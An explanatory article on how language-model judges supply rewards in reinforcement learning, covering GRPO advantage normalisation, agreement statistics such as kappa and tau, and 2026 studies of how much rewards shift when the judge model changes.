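# How much an AI-generated reward depends on which language model gives it

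## How does a language model supply a reward, and what would make that reward robust?

A large language model first learns to predict text from a vast collection of writing. Developers then adjust it to follow instructions, answer questions usefully and decline dangerous requests. Much of this later work uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes an answer, the answer receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm changes the model's parameters to make well-rewarded answers more likely. Researchers call the model in training the policy. If the task is a sum or a piece of code, a short program can check the result and supply the reward. No such program exists for a medical explanation or a summary of a long post, so someone or something has to judge the answer.

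People originally judged the policy's outputs, but now a second language model, the judge, often does it. Judges differ in size, price and origin, and the policy learns whatever the chosen judge rewards. Developers can choose a judge on cost alone if any competent one would give much the same rewards, but otherwise their choice also affects how the finished model behaves.

### Why models took over from human raters

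Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on people comparing answers. In the standard recipe described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), developers train a model to follow requests, collect human preferences between pairs of answers, fit a reward model to those preferences, and then train the first model, called the policy, against the reward model. Lambert puts the cost of one human preference in 2026 at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and the cost of one from a model such as GPT-4o at less than a cent.

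Cost was only one of the original reasons for using AI feedback. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic wanted to learn whether AI systems could help to supervise other AI systems as these approached human ability. They also wanted to stop their assistant from dodging sensitive questions, a habit that human raters had rewarded, and to replace tens of thousands of human labels with a short list of written principles that anyone could read. Developers can change a principle without collecting new labels from raters.

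Bai and colleagues had a model write two answers to a prompt likely to provoke a harmful reply. A feedback model then received the prompt, both answers and one of 16 principles, drawn at random, as a multiple-choice question with options A and B. The probabilities it assigned to A and B became the preference label, so a label could record a 70–30 preference rather than just "A". This produced 182,831 comparisons of harmlessness, which were mixed with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. The system that gave reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) its name therefore used both AI and human feedback.

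The models Bai and colleagues used in 2022 are outdated, but one of their findings still matters. When the feedback model wrote out its reasoning before choosing, its probabilities went to nearly 0 or 1, and policies trained on those labels drifted towards extreme answers. Restricting the probabilities to between 40 and 60 percent led to better behaviour, even though it changed only the recorded confidence and not which answer was preferred.

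Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while model labels have little noise and a lot of bias. Noise tends to average out over thousands of comparisons, but a bias points the same way every time, so a policy trained on those labels will learn it. The rule is a practitioner's generalisation, not a measurement, but it explains why it could matter which model is the judge, even if each one is very consistent.

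### Three routes from a judgement to a number

The oldest method uses a language model to label pairs of answers, then trains a reward model on those labels. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) gave the judge a text and two candidate answers, and read off the probabilities that its next word would be "1" or "2". Judges tend to favour an answer for its position, so they presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results. If an answer gets a probability of 0.8 when listed first and 0.6 when listed second, its label is 0.7.

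A smaller model then learns to produce scores that reproduce the labels. The usual link between scores and preferences is the Bradley-Terry model, in which r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two answers:

P(answer 1 beats answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If two answers have equal scores, each has an even chance of winning. If answer 1 scores 1 point higher, it has a 73% chance, and if it scores 2 points higher, 88%. When the label names a winner, training minimises −log P(winner beats loser), averaged over all pairs. When a pair has a soft label of 0.7 instead, the gap that best fits that pair alone is about 0.85. Adding 5 to every score changes none of the probabilities, because they depend only on the gaps between scores.

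Once the reward model is trained, the judge is no longer used. The reward model approximates the judge's preferences on answers written by an early version of the policy. As the policy changes, its answers look less like those, and the reward model becomes less accurate. Lee and colleagues found that human evaluators liked policies trained on model labels about as well as policies trained on human labels. To avoid the problem of an outdated reward model, they also tried leaving it out.

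In that second route, direct scoring, the judge rates each new answer from 1 to 10 while training runs. Lee and colleagues did not take the single most likely rating. They computed the expected score, where P(i) is the probability that the judge assigns to rating i:

score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10) = Σ i · P(i)

Suppose the judge assigns probabilities of 0.2 to a rating of 6, 0.5 to 7 and 0.3 to 8. The expected score is 1.2 + 3.5 + 2.4 = 7.1, or about 0.36 when rescaled linearly to the range from −1 to 1. If another judge swapped the probabilities of 6 and 8, its most likely rating would still be 7, but its expected score would be 6.9, so the expected score reflects a difference that the most likely rating does not.

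Rubric scoring breaks the judgement into pieces. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt, for instance that a medical answer names the right drug or warns of a side effect. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, let the judge decide separately whether the answer meets each criterion, and set the reward to the weighted share that it meets:

reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

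Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. The weights were 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. If a rubric has one criterion of each kind, an answer that meets all but the important one earns 2.2 / 2.9, or 0.76. In a variant, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one overall rating. Policies trained with that variant beat those trained on plain 1–10 ratings by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians.

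Rubrics have spread because they allow reinforcement learning on tasks that lack a checkable answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) surveys this extension across several domains. Rubrics also allow a second model to influence the reward, since one model can write them and another can apply them. In the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues, GPT-4o and o3-mini wrote the rubrics and GPT-4o-mini applied them. If someone replaces the judge but keeps the rubrics, the reward still depends partly on the judgement of the model that wrote them.

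### What training does with the scores

A reward has no effect until an algorithm turns it into a change in the policy, and the algorithm can discard much of what distinguishes two judges. The relevant one here is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and which most of the rubric experiments use. For each prompt the policy writes a group of answers: 64 in *DeepSeekMath*, 16 in the work of Gunjal and colleagues. The judge scores them all. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation:

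advantage of answer i = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

A positive advantage makes an answer more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. The table shows this for five imaginary judges who score the same four answers.

| Judge | Scores for answers 1 to 4 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.224 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 |
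| B | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.112 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 |
| C | 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.224 | −1.34, −0.45, +1.34, +0.45 |
| D | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.70 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| E | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.269 | −0.93, −0.56, −0.19, +1.67 |

Judge B gives much higher scores than judge A and spreads them over half the range, and the two never give an answer the same score. Yet they produce nearly the same update. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that a fixed amount a judge adds to the score of every answer to one prompt cancels. Stretching or shrinking the scores almost cancels too. It doesn't cancel exactly because implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, as *OR Else* (2026) explains. The advantages from A and B are therefore proportional but not quite identical, as *Self-Evolving Spatial Reasoning in Vision Language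 Models via Geometric Logic Consistency* (2026) proves for a related reward.

The same cancellation applies to two formulas for rubrics that give faults a negative weight. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) credits an answer for each fault it avoids and divides by the sum of all weights, ignoring their signs. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) subtracts for each fault the answer commits and divides by the sum of the positive weights alone. For any one prompt, each reward is a shifted and rescaled version of the other, so both give the same training signal under GRPO.

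Judge C has the same average and spread as A but swaps the top two answers, so the policy moves most towards answer 3 instead of answer 4. A shared ranking is not enough to make two judges interchangeable. Judge E ranks the answers as A does but spaces the scores differently, which changes the update. Answer 3 is above average under A and becomes more likely, but E scores answer 4 so highly that the mean rises above answer 3's score, and answer 3 becomes less likely.

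The policy learns nothing from Judge D's scores. This happens in practice because judges that score answers one at a time often give the top mark. *GRRM* (2026), a study of machine translation that tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 as judges, calls this saturation and says it shrinks the score differences the policy learns from. Zhang and colleagues found fewer tied answers in all eight of their settings when judges gave ratings from 0 to 10 instead of true-or-false verdicts on each criterion.

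Near-ties can be worse than ties. If a judge gives three answers 0.70 and one 0.71, the standard deviation is so small that the last answer gets an advantage of +1.73, which is larger than any in judge A's row. A difference of 0.01, which may be an accident, then has more effect than a difference of 0.6. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows that in recommendation systems, one vote out of 40 could earn the same advantage as all 40, but describes this as a worst case, not the typical one. A variant of GRPO called Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation. Lambert sees a trade-off, because the variant also gives less weight to hard questions where only one or two answers succeed. A and B would also no longer be equivalent under Dr. GRPO, since A's update would be twice as large as B's.

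Because the whole group shares one mean and one standard deviation, changing a single score changes every advantage. If judge A raises answer 4 from 0.8 to 1.0 and leaves the other scores unchanged, the advantage of answer 3 falls from 0.45 to 0.17. The final update is a sum in which each advantage multiplies the direction of parameter change that would make its answer more likely, and those directions depend on the current state of the policy. In *SetGRPO*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) scored the same groups of answers from real training data twice with the same grader. They found that similar shifts in the advantages could lead to quite different updates, and that the two scorings sometimes produced updates that pointed partly against each other.

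### Four things that "robust" can mean

Claims that AI feedback is or is not reliable often slide between four properties.

Repeatability is how often one judge gives the same verdict when it judges the same item again. Zhang and colleagues measure it by giving the judge each answer and criterion five times and averaging how closely the verdicts match across the ten possible pairs. Agreement is how often two different judges give the same verdict on the same item. Validity is how well the verdicts match the quality they are meant to measure. Stability of the trained policy is how little the finished policies differ when only the judge changes between two training runs.

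None of these properties guarantees the next. A judge that always prefers the longer answer is perfectly repeatable, and two such judges agree perfectly, but neither has much validity. A judge with random lapses has poor repeatability but might still train a decent policy if the lapses cancel out over many prompts. Stability is possible even when judges disagree, as judges A and B show. It can also fail when judges agree on nearly everything, because the policy changes in response to the reward and may start to produce the kind of answer they disagree about.

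Validity is the hardest to measure because open-ended tasks have no answer key. Researchers commonly measure agreement with stronger models instead. Zhang and colleagues define accuracy as the share of verdicts that match the majority of GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Mahmoud and colleagues use a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which they describe as a stronger reference, not the truth. They also compared the panel's members with human graders. The members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, a measure out of 100 that weighs passes and fails equally, which is about as well as human graders match one another. A mistake shared by all the strong models would still go unnoticed wherever the panel is the only check.

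Even a sound measure of validity does not necessarily predict which judge is useful in training. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, Zhang and colleagues found that 0–10 ratings were less accurate than true-or-false verdicts in all four settings, yet the policies trained on the ratings scored higher in seven of eight comparisons. This is probably because ratings produce fewer ties, as noted above, so more groups provide a training signal. The policies were small, with under two billion parameters, and many of the gains were slight, so the result should be given limited weight.

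Testing the policy's stability directly requires training more than one policy. Mahmoud and colleagues trained pairs of policies on the same medical or scientific prompts with identical settings, varying only the training judge, the model that supplies the reward. They used their panel only for evaluation. Far more studies measure agreement, which requires no training, so the statistics of agreement need some care.

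### Why raw agreement misleads

Two judges can agree on 85% of answers and still do only slightly better than chance. For example, two judges might each pass 180 of 200 answers, or 90%. If both pass 165 and both fail 5, they agree on 170, or 85%. Two judges who each passed 90% of answers at random would agree 82% of the time, because both would pass 81% and both would fail 1%.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this. With pₒ for the observed agreement and pₑ for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

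κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Here kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17. Of the 20 answers that one judge fails, the other fails only 5. When a policy already writes mostly acceptable answers, much of the information in the reward comes from those failures.

Kappa also has a weakness, which is that the same raw agreement gives very different kappas depending on how common passes are. If each judge passed half of the answers and they still agreed on 85%, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.70. Kappas from easy and hard sets of prompts are therefore not directly comparable, and it helps to know the pass rates as well.

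Cohen's kappa handles two raters and, in its basic form, treats every disagreement alike. Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, copes with any number of raters, with missing ratings, and with scales on which some disagreements are larger than others. It compares the observed disagreement Dₒ with the disagreement Dₑ that would arise if the same ratings fell on the items at random:

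α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

The usual measure of disagreement between numerical scores is the squared difference, so a gap between 0.2 and 0.8 counts far more than one between 0.7 and 0.8.

Alpha measures whether raters give the same scores, but GRPO uses only the differences within a group, so alpha can be a poor guide to whether two judges would produce the same update. The imaginary judges A and B have an alpha of only 0.30 even though their updates are identical, while A and C, who would push the policy towards different answers, have an alpha of 0.825. The correlation between two judges' scores within each group is closer to what GRPO uses, and it equals the cosine of the angle between their lists of advantages. It is 1 for A and B, 0.91 for A and E, and 0.8 for A and C. It is undefined for judge D, whose scores never vary.

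## How far do different language models agree when they judge the same answers?

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, asked 21 judges from nine providers to pick the better answer in the same set of pairs. The judges ranged from GPT-4o and Mixtral 8x22B, released in 2024, to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in early 2026. The team collected about 541,000 verdicts over five weeks in March and April 2026. The team did not train a policy on them, so the results concern only the judges.

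The pairs came from three benchmarks that define the correct verdict differently. For MT-Bench, human experts chose which of two chatbot answers they preferred, or called a tie. JudgeBench covers mathematics, coding, creative writing and analysis, and its labels mark which answer is objectively correct. RewardBench pairs an answer marked as chosen with one marked as rejected. The table gives the lowest and highest figures among the 21 judges.

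| Benchmark | Pairs | What the label records | Raw agreement with the label | Kappa with the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 2,391 | Expert preference | 78.8–85.1% | 0.38–0.51 |
| JudgeBench | 350 | Objective correctness | 64.5–96.4% | 0.27–0.88 |
| RewardBench | 2,981 | Chosen over rejected | 82.9–95.6% | 0.62–0.90 |

The choice of judge seems to matter little on MT-Bench, where all 21 judges fall within about six points of one another, but more on JudgeBench, where the best judge picked the correct answer 96% of the time and the worst 64.5%. Guessing would score 50%. The judges' rankings also differed between the benchmarks, with Llama 3.3 70B coming fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench.

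Norman and colleagues report that kappa on MT-Bench is on average 39 points lower than raw agreement. They attribute the gap to chance, but chance cannot explain most of it. They put chance agreement on MT-Bench at about one third, and with that baseline a raw agreement of 85% would give a kappa of 0.78, not the roughly 0.48 they report. A kappa of 0.48 corresponds to about 65% agreement. Ties are a more likely cause, because the raw figure leaves out every pair that the expert called a tie, while the kappa apparently includes them.

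Agreement rates between judges also depend on how ties are counted, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing the rule for ties. In *MindTailor* (2026), a study of emotional support, three judges compared answers from rival systems. Any two judges gave the same verdict on 66–76% of pairs of answers when a tie counted as a verdict, and on 82–91% when pairs that either judge called a tie were excluded.

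How often two judges match the correct labels limits how often they can agree or disagree with each other. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 96.4% of JudgeBench and Qwen 3 8B on 64.5%, so the two must have disagreed on at least 32% of the pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, at 96.4% and 95.6%, must have agreed on at least 92%. On MT-Bench the limits are too wide to be useful, because two judges that each match the experts on 85% of the pairs could agree with each other on anywhere from 70% to 100% of them.

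### What "reliability without validity" means

Norman and colleagues use "reliability" in their title to mean repeatability, the term used here. They gave 17 of the judges the same items three to five times and computed Krippendorff's alpha across the runs. Alpha averaged 0.94 on MT-Bench and 0.91 on JudgeBench, so most judges nearly always gave the same judgment when shown the same item again.

Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge on MT-Bench, with an alpha of 0.992, but also one of the least valid. Swapping the order of the two answers changed its verdict on 19% of MT-Bench pairs and 37% of JudgeBench pairs, and its kappa with the JudgeBench labels was only 0.29. Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower alpha, 0.958, but swapping the answers changed its verdict on about 4% of MT-Bench pairs and about 2% of JudgeBench pairs, and its JudgeBench kappa was 0.88.

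Lee and colleagues presented the answers in both orders and averaged the results. If the verdict flips with the order, averaging turns it into a near-tie, which removes the bias but can't recover a preference between the answers.

These alphas are probably close to the best achievable, because the team set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to 0 and turned off or limited the reasoning that many current models write before they answer. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, used a temperature of 1 and asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini the same 29 questions 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts differed from its own majority verdict, and the two judges agreed with each other on 76% of questions, a kappa of 0.51. The study is small, both models are old, and the order of the answers varied between repeats, so some of the instability may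 be position bias. Still, it shows that a single comparison of two judges overstates their real differences, because part of the disagreement is each judge's own noise.

### Agreement between one judge and another

Several benchmark papers from 2026 compare judges directly with one another, usually to check their own grading. They cover software specifications (*SLR-Eval*, 2026), the work of research agents (*ARE-bench*, 2026), how models adapt to context (*ContextAdapt*, 2026), and agents' calls to software tools (*AgentJudgeBench*, 2026). *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines flattery by having judges decide which of two answers did more to validate the user.

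| Study | Type of verdict | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SLR-Eval* | Criterion met or not | 94% | 0.84 |
| *ARE-bench* | Checklist item passed or failed | 93% | 0.72 |
| *ContextAdapt* | Outcome correct or not | 91–95% | 0.40–0.58 |
| *AgentJudgeBench* | Tool call graded against a reference | 70–89% | 0.23–0.61 |
| *From Preference Data to Personalization* | Which answer validates more | – | 0.29–0.41 |

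Judges agree most when they check one explicit criterion at a time, and least when they decide which of two answers has more of some quality. The kappas are only roughly comparable because pass rates differ between the studies.

Two models can agree on most verdicts even when one passes many of the items the other fails, as the counts in *ARE-bench* show. A DeepSeek model and a Qwen model each gave 9,874 verdicts on the same checklist items. Both passed 8,043 items and both failed 1,116, so they agreed 92.8% of the time, with a kappa of 0.72 (calculated here from the counts). Of the 715 items they disagreed on, Qwen passed 648 and DeepSeek passed 67. Overall, Qwen passed 37% of the items that DeepSeek failed.

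If Qwen's leniency raised the score of every answer to a prompt by the same amount, GRPO would cancel the increase. That would require Qwen to give credit for the same number of unmet, equally weighted items in each answer. If it gives one answer credit despite a missing source but gives the next no such credit, the difference between their scores changes, and so does the update.

Judges seem to agree more when they use written criteria. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), two successive generations of one model family graded the severity of the same 171 test cases for clinical notes. They agreed on 66% of the grades, a kappa of only 0.18. The researchers then wrote a rubric with three defined grades, worked examples and a four-step procedure. Two judges from different families used that rubric on 683 cases and reached a kappa of 0.66. The second comparison also used different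 judges and a larger set of cases, so the rubric may not explain all of the increase. But one family's grades changed considerably once it had the rubric, which suggests that the rubric explains much of it.

In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), the choice of judge accounted for 0.2% of the variance in scores when judges marked exam answers with a rubric. Without the rubric, the judges gave higher scores and agreed less. Most of the rubric's value came from the official answer it contained, so the judges were largely matching answers against a key. Similarly, *AgentJudgeBench* found that judges agreed less the more they differed in size, but only when they had no reference answer. Many of the tasks that need a language model as judge have no official answer, so the 0.2% figure probably doesn't apply to them.

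### When a new version replaces the old one

Developers often switch to a new judge from the same model family because the provider has released a new version. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) studied changes within two families, using four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax, from M2 to M2.7. They tested each change on three sets of paired answers, with 419 adversarial pairs from LLMBar, 894 pairs from PandaLM, and 1,997 from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous chatbots.

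After correcting for 18 tests, the only reliable gain in accuracy was between the Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and only on LLMBar and Chatbot Arena. On LLMBar, accuracy rose from 46% to 62%. On PandaLM, the largest Qwen3 model was 77% accurate and the smallest was 78% accurate. Accuracy changed by at most 2.2 points from one MiniMax release to the next.

Two judges can be equally accurate and still give different rewards. Yang and colleagues used McNemar's test, which checks whether a new judge corrects more verdicts than it newly gets wrong. If a new version corrected 60 of the 894 PandaLM verdicts and made 60 correct ones wrong, its accuracy would be the same and the test would find no difference, but 13% of the preference labels would have changed. The MiniMax result therefore shows that the upgrades did not reliably improve accuracy, but a policy could still have received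 different feedback from each release.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, looked at the individual scores. They took proposals for machine-learning research, derived from conference submissions, and had an old and a new version of three open-weight judges rate them with the same instructions. They describe a judge's score for a proposal x as

s(x) = g(w · z(x) + b)

Here z(x) lists the judge's assessments of separate qualities such as soundness and novelty, w gives each quality's weight, b is an offset, and g is an increasing function that turns the result into a rating. A new version can differ in three ways. If b changes, the judge becomes stricter or more lenient but ranks the proposals as before. If w changes, some proposals move above others in the ranking. If g becomes nearly flat, different proposals receive the same rating.

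The next table shows the results for the main pool of proposals. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings match. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, and if there are no ties, a tau of 0.6 means that 80% of pairs are in the same order in both rankings. Because the same judge can also rank the proposals differently from one run to the next, the researchers scored the pool a second time with each version. The fourth column gives the tau between each version's two runs.

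| Replacement | Shift in average score, in standard deviations | Tau, old against new | Tau of each version with itself | Tied pairs under the new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 0.61 | 0.70 and 0.68 | 18% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter, within error | 0.51 | 0.70 and 0.82 | 26% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 0.18 | 0.34 and 0.76 | 86% |

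In all three families, the old and new versions agreed with each other less than either agreed with itself, so the replacement changed the ranking by more than noise would. For Qwen the margin is small, and the main change is in leniency. Gemma's average barely moved, but the new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the weakest third of proposals and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third. Zhang and Yang take this reversal to show that the ranking changed, but a judge that only spread its scores more widely could also produce it. The low tau is better evidence of a changed ranking, as is their finding that a linear conversion from old scores to new ones removed less than 8% of the variation between proposals.

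Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same rating. Only the ratings had become uninformative, since the model still wrote a different justification for each proposal and, when asked only to list defects, separated good proposals from bad ones at least as well as its predecessor. Rewording the instructions restored part of the spread in ratings, and the problem did not occur at all on a set of code reviews. A developer who tested the new version only on code, or read only a few of its justifications, would have missed the problem.

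Newer versions were not consistently stricter either. GPT-5.5 scored the proposals 0.73 standard deviations lower than GPT-5.4, while DeepSeek's larger V4 model was more lenient than the smaller one on a set of 48. Swapping judges between model families changed the rankings more, with a median tau of 0.30 across twelve pairs of judges. But eight of those pairs include one of the two Mistral models, one of which was very noisy and the other had collapsed, so the median probably overstates how much rankings change when one sound judge replaces another.

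### Which of these changes would alter a GRPO update

A change in strictness cancels out of the advantages if it shifts every score in the group by the same amount. Zhang and Yang's formula adds the offset before applying g, so the cancellation is exact only where g is a straight line. It fails near the top of the scale. Suppose an old judge scores four answers 6, 7, 8 and 9 out of 10, and a new judge adds two points to each but cannot exceed 10, giving 8, 9, 10 and 10. The advantages of the two best answers change from +0.45 and +1.34 to +0.90 each, so the policy no longer learns which of them is better.

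A changed ranking always alters the update, as it did for the imaginary judge C. Adjusting the average or spread of the scores can't correct this, because two answers that had the same old score may need different new ones.

If a judge loses so much resolution that it gives the same rating 93% of the time, and the ratings are independent, all 16 answers in a group will tie in about 31% of groups, and the policy will learn nothing from those groups. In many of the others, a single answer will differ and, like the near-tie described earlier, receive an outsized advantage, here 3.87 or −3.87, so the policy will learn mostly from rare exceptions. Lee and colleagues' expected score might preserve some of the lost detail, but Zhang and Yang did not test that.

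Their proposals were also separate pieces of work, whereas GRPO compares several answers to one prompt. A new judge might give lower scores on one topic and higher scores on another, which would change the ranking of a mixed pool but not the ranking of answers to the same prompt. But one policy's answers to the same prompt are usually close in quality, which is when judges are most likely to disagree. The taus above therefore can't be used to predict how much a new judge would change the update.

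### When the judge stays the same and the answers improve

Feedback can also change when the judge stays the same. Many developers fine-tune a small model to act as a judge because it is cheaper than calling a large one. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how well such judges evaluate answers from models stronger than those whose answers they were trained on.

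One study sorted nine models into a weak group, which solved 17–26% of a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, and a strong group, which solved 42–50%. It then trained three models, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, to judge answers, using pairs from the weak group. Each was trained with three different methods, producing nine judges. Each test pair contained one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model. All nine judges were less accurate on the strong group's answers than on the weak group's, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points.

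Part of that loss could arise because a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot, whatever data the judge was trained on. To test this, the team trained new judges on the strong models' answers. The new judges beat the old ones on those answers in all nine cases, by 0.3 to 7.6 points, so outdated training data accounts for some of the loss. On weak models' answers, the new judges scored between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than judges trained on such answers. New questions reduced accuracy more than new answers did, with lower scores on questions absent from training in all but one of 18 comparisons, by as much as 10.2 points.

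Nearly all of these models date from 2024, so the exact losses are out of date. The mechanism still matters for training because the policy is meant to improve. A judge fine-tuned on the policy's early answers will end up grading answers from a stronger model than the ones it learned from, just as a fixed reward model does. Singh and colleagues did not test large general-purpose judges, which may do better.

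### Similar rankings of whole systems, different verdicts on answers

Researchers often defend their choice of judge by showing that another judge ranks the tested models in nearly the same order. *Magis-Bench* (2026), which tests models on magistrate-level legal tasks, reports a mean rank correlation (tau) of 0.91 between the rankings from four large judges. In *ARE-bench*, the rankings from the Qwen and DeepSeek judges had a rank correlation of 0.96, even though Qwen passed more than a third of the items that DeepSeek failed.

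The two results are compatible because a ranking of models averages over many answers, so disagreements in opposite directions cancel. Averaging doesn't guarantee that rankings will match, though. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five recent models judge answers from nine chatbots in 4,000 Chatbot Arena contests, then compared each judge's ranking of the chatbots with the ranking from human votes. The rank correlation (tau) was 0.89 for both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 0.67 for both Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and 0.17 for GPT-6 Luna.

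Those figures also show that some judges disagreed with one another. The nine chatbots form 36 pairs. Haiku ordered 2 of these pairs differently from the voters and Luna 15, so Haiku and Luna must have disagreed on at least 13. Han and Kim ran Luna with its reasoning turned off, and they note that this setting, rather than the model itself, may explain Luna's result. A developer who wants a cheap training judge might well choose the same setting.

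Averaging helps a training reward less than it helps a ranking of models, because the advantages for each prompt are calculated from only a few scores. The relevant figure for training is therefore how often judges agree on single verdicts. Two capable judges with explicit criteria can often agree on about nine verdicts in ten, though their disagreements may be concentrated among the failing answers. The evidence does not support treating judges as interchangeable when they must choose the better of two similar answers or give an overall rating without a rubric.

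Models can share the same errors, so high agreement would not show that the judges are right. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clearer rubrics made judges agree more with one another but no more with people. Comparing judges on fixed answers also does not show what happens in training, where each round of rewards changes what the policy writes next.

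## Does a model that gives good feedback on one task do so on another?

Developers seldom have labelled examples of the exact task a judge will grade, so they often choose a judge by its results on a public benchmark. This works only if judges that do well on one task also do well on others. In the comparison of 21 judges, the ranking changed from one benchmark to the next, which gives some reason to doubt this. But all three benchmarks tested the same kind of task, choosing the better of two answers.

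In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) tested 11 judges on many more kinds of question. They used more than 70,000 items from 20 datasets that people had already labelled, including translations, summaries, recipes and mathematical reasoning. The judges, such as GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5, date from 2024, so their scores are out of date, but newer judges are uneven across tasks in a similar way.

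The table covers the six judges that gave a usable verdict at least 98% of the time. It gives kappa with the human labels when the verdict is a category, such as safe or unsafe, and Spearman's correlation, which can be read like tau, when the verdict is a rating. The last column shows how well one human rater matches the combined verdict of all the raters, where the dataset allows that comparison.

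| What the judge had to assess | Measure | Lowest judge | Highest judge | One human rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which answer follows the instruction | Kappa | 0.54 | 0.84 | – |
| The same, with wrong answers designed to fool judges | Kappa | 0.06 | 0.58 | – |
| Whether a summary fits the facts in its source | Kappa | 0.13 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Whether a user's message is toxic or a jailbreak attempt | Kappa | 0.28 | 0.49 | – |
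| Whether a chatbot's reply is safe | Kappa | −0.24 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| How serious a medical question is and how risky the answer | Kappa | −0.03 | 0.01 | – |
| Quality of reasoning on school mathematics | Spearman | 0.68 | 0.83 | – |
| Quality of a recipe | Spearman | 0.32 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Quality of Chinese–English translations from 2023 | Spearman | 0.14 | 0.19 | – |

GPT-4o's kappas varied across datasets with a standard deviation of 0.32, while the six judges' kappas on a single dataset typically had a standard deviation of about 0.13. Some of the variation between datasets comes from differences in how common each label is, but the task still seems to have affected validity more than the choice of judge did.

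The best judge also changed with the question, even on the same material. Two of the datasets use the same 1,043 English sentences. In judging whether a sentence is acceptable, Mixtral 8x7B came first of the six with a kappa of 0.55, and GPT-4o came fifth with 0.34. In identifying which grammatical constructions a sentence contains, GPT-4o came first with 0.47, and Mixtral 8x7B came fifth with 0.21.

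Judges did worst on safety. Bavaresco and colleagues attribute this partly to refusals, because they replaced each missing verdict with a random one, and GPT-4o gave a usable verdict on only 35% of the medical items. But refusals can't be the whole explanation, since Llama 3.1 70B answered 96% of those items and still had a kappa of −0.03. On the chatbot replies, nearly all verdicts were usable, but the judges tended to choose "unsafe" or "unsure" over "safe", which pushed their kappas below zero. A judge that did the same in training would produce many groups of tied answers.

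Judges can differ little from one another and still all be poor. On the 2023 translations, the six judges' correlations with the human ratings were within 0.05 of one another, so the choice of judge seems not to matter, but none of them tracked those ratings well.

All the models also agreed with human judgments more on human-written text than on machine-written text. The two groups contain different tasks, so the source of the text may not be the cause. But a training judge grades only machine-written answers, so a benchmark built from human writing could overstate how well the judge will perform in use.

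### When the wording or layout changes

In *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), Dev, Sloan and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, tested whether a model's verdicts stay correct when someone alters the text it judges. They used four benchmarks. In FORTRESS and HarmBench, the model judges whether an answer is harmful. PERSUADE contains school essays scored from 1 to 6, and AgentHarm contains records of AI agents carrying out harmful requests in several steps.

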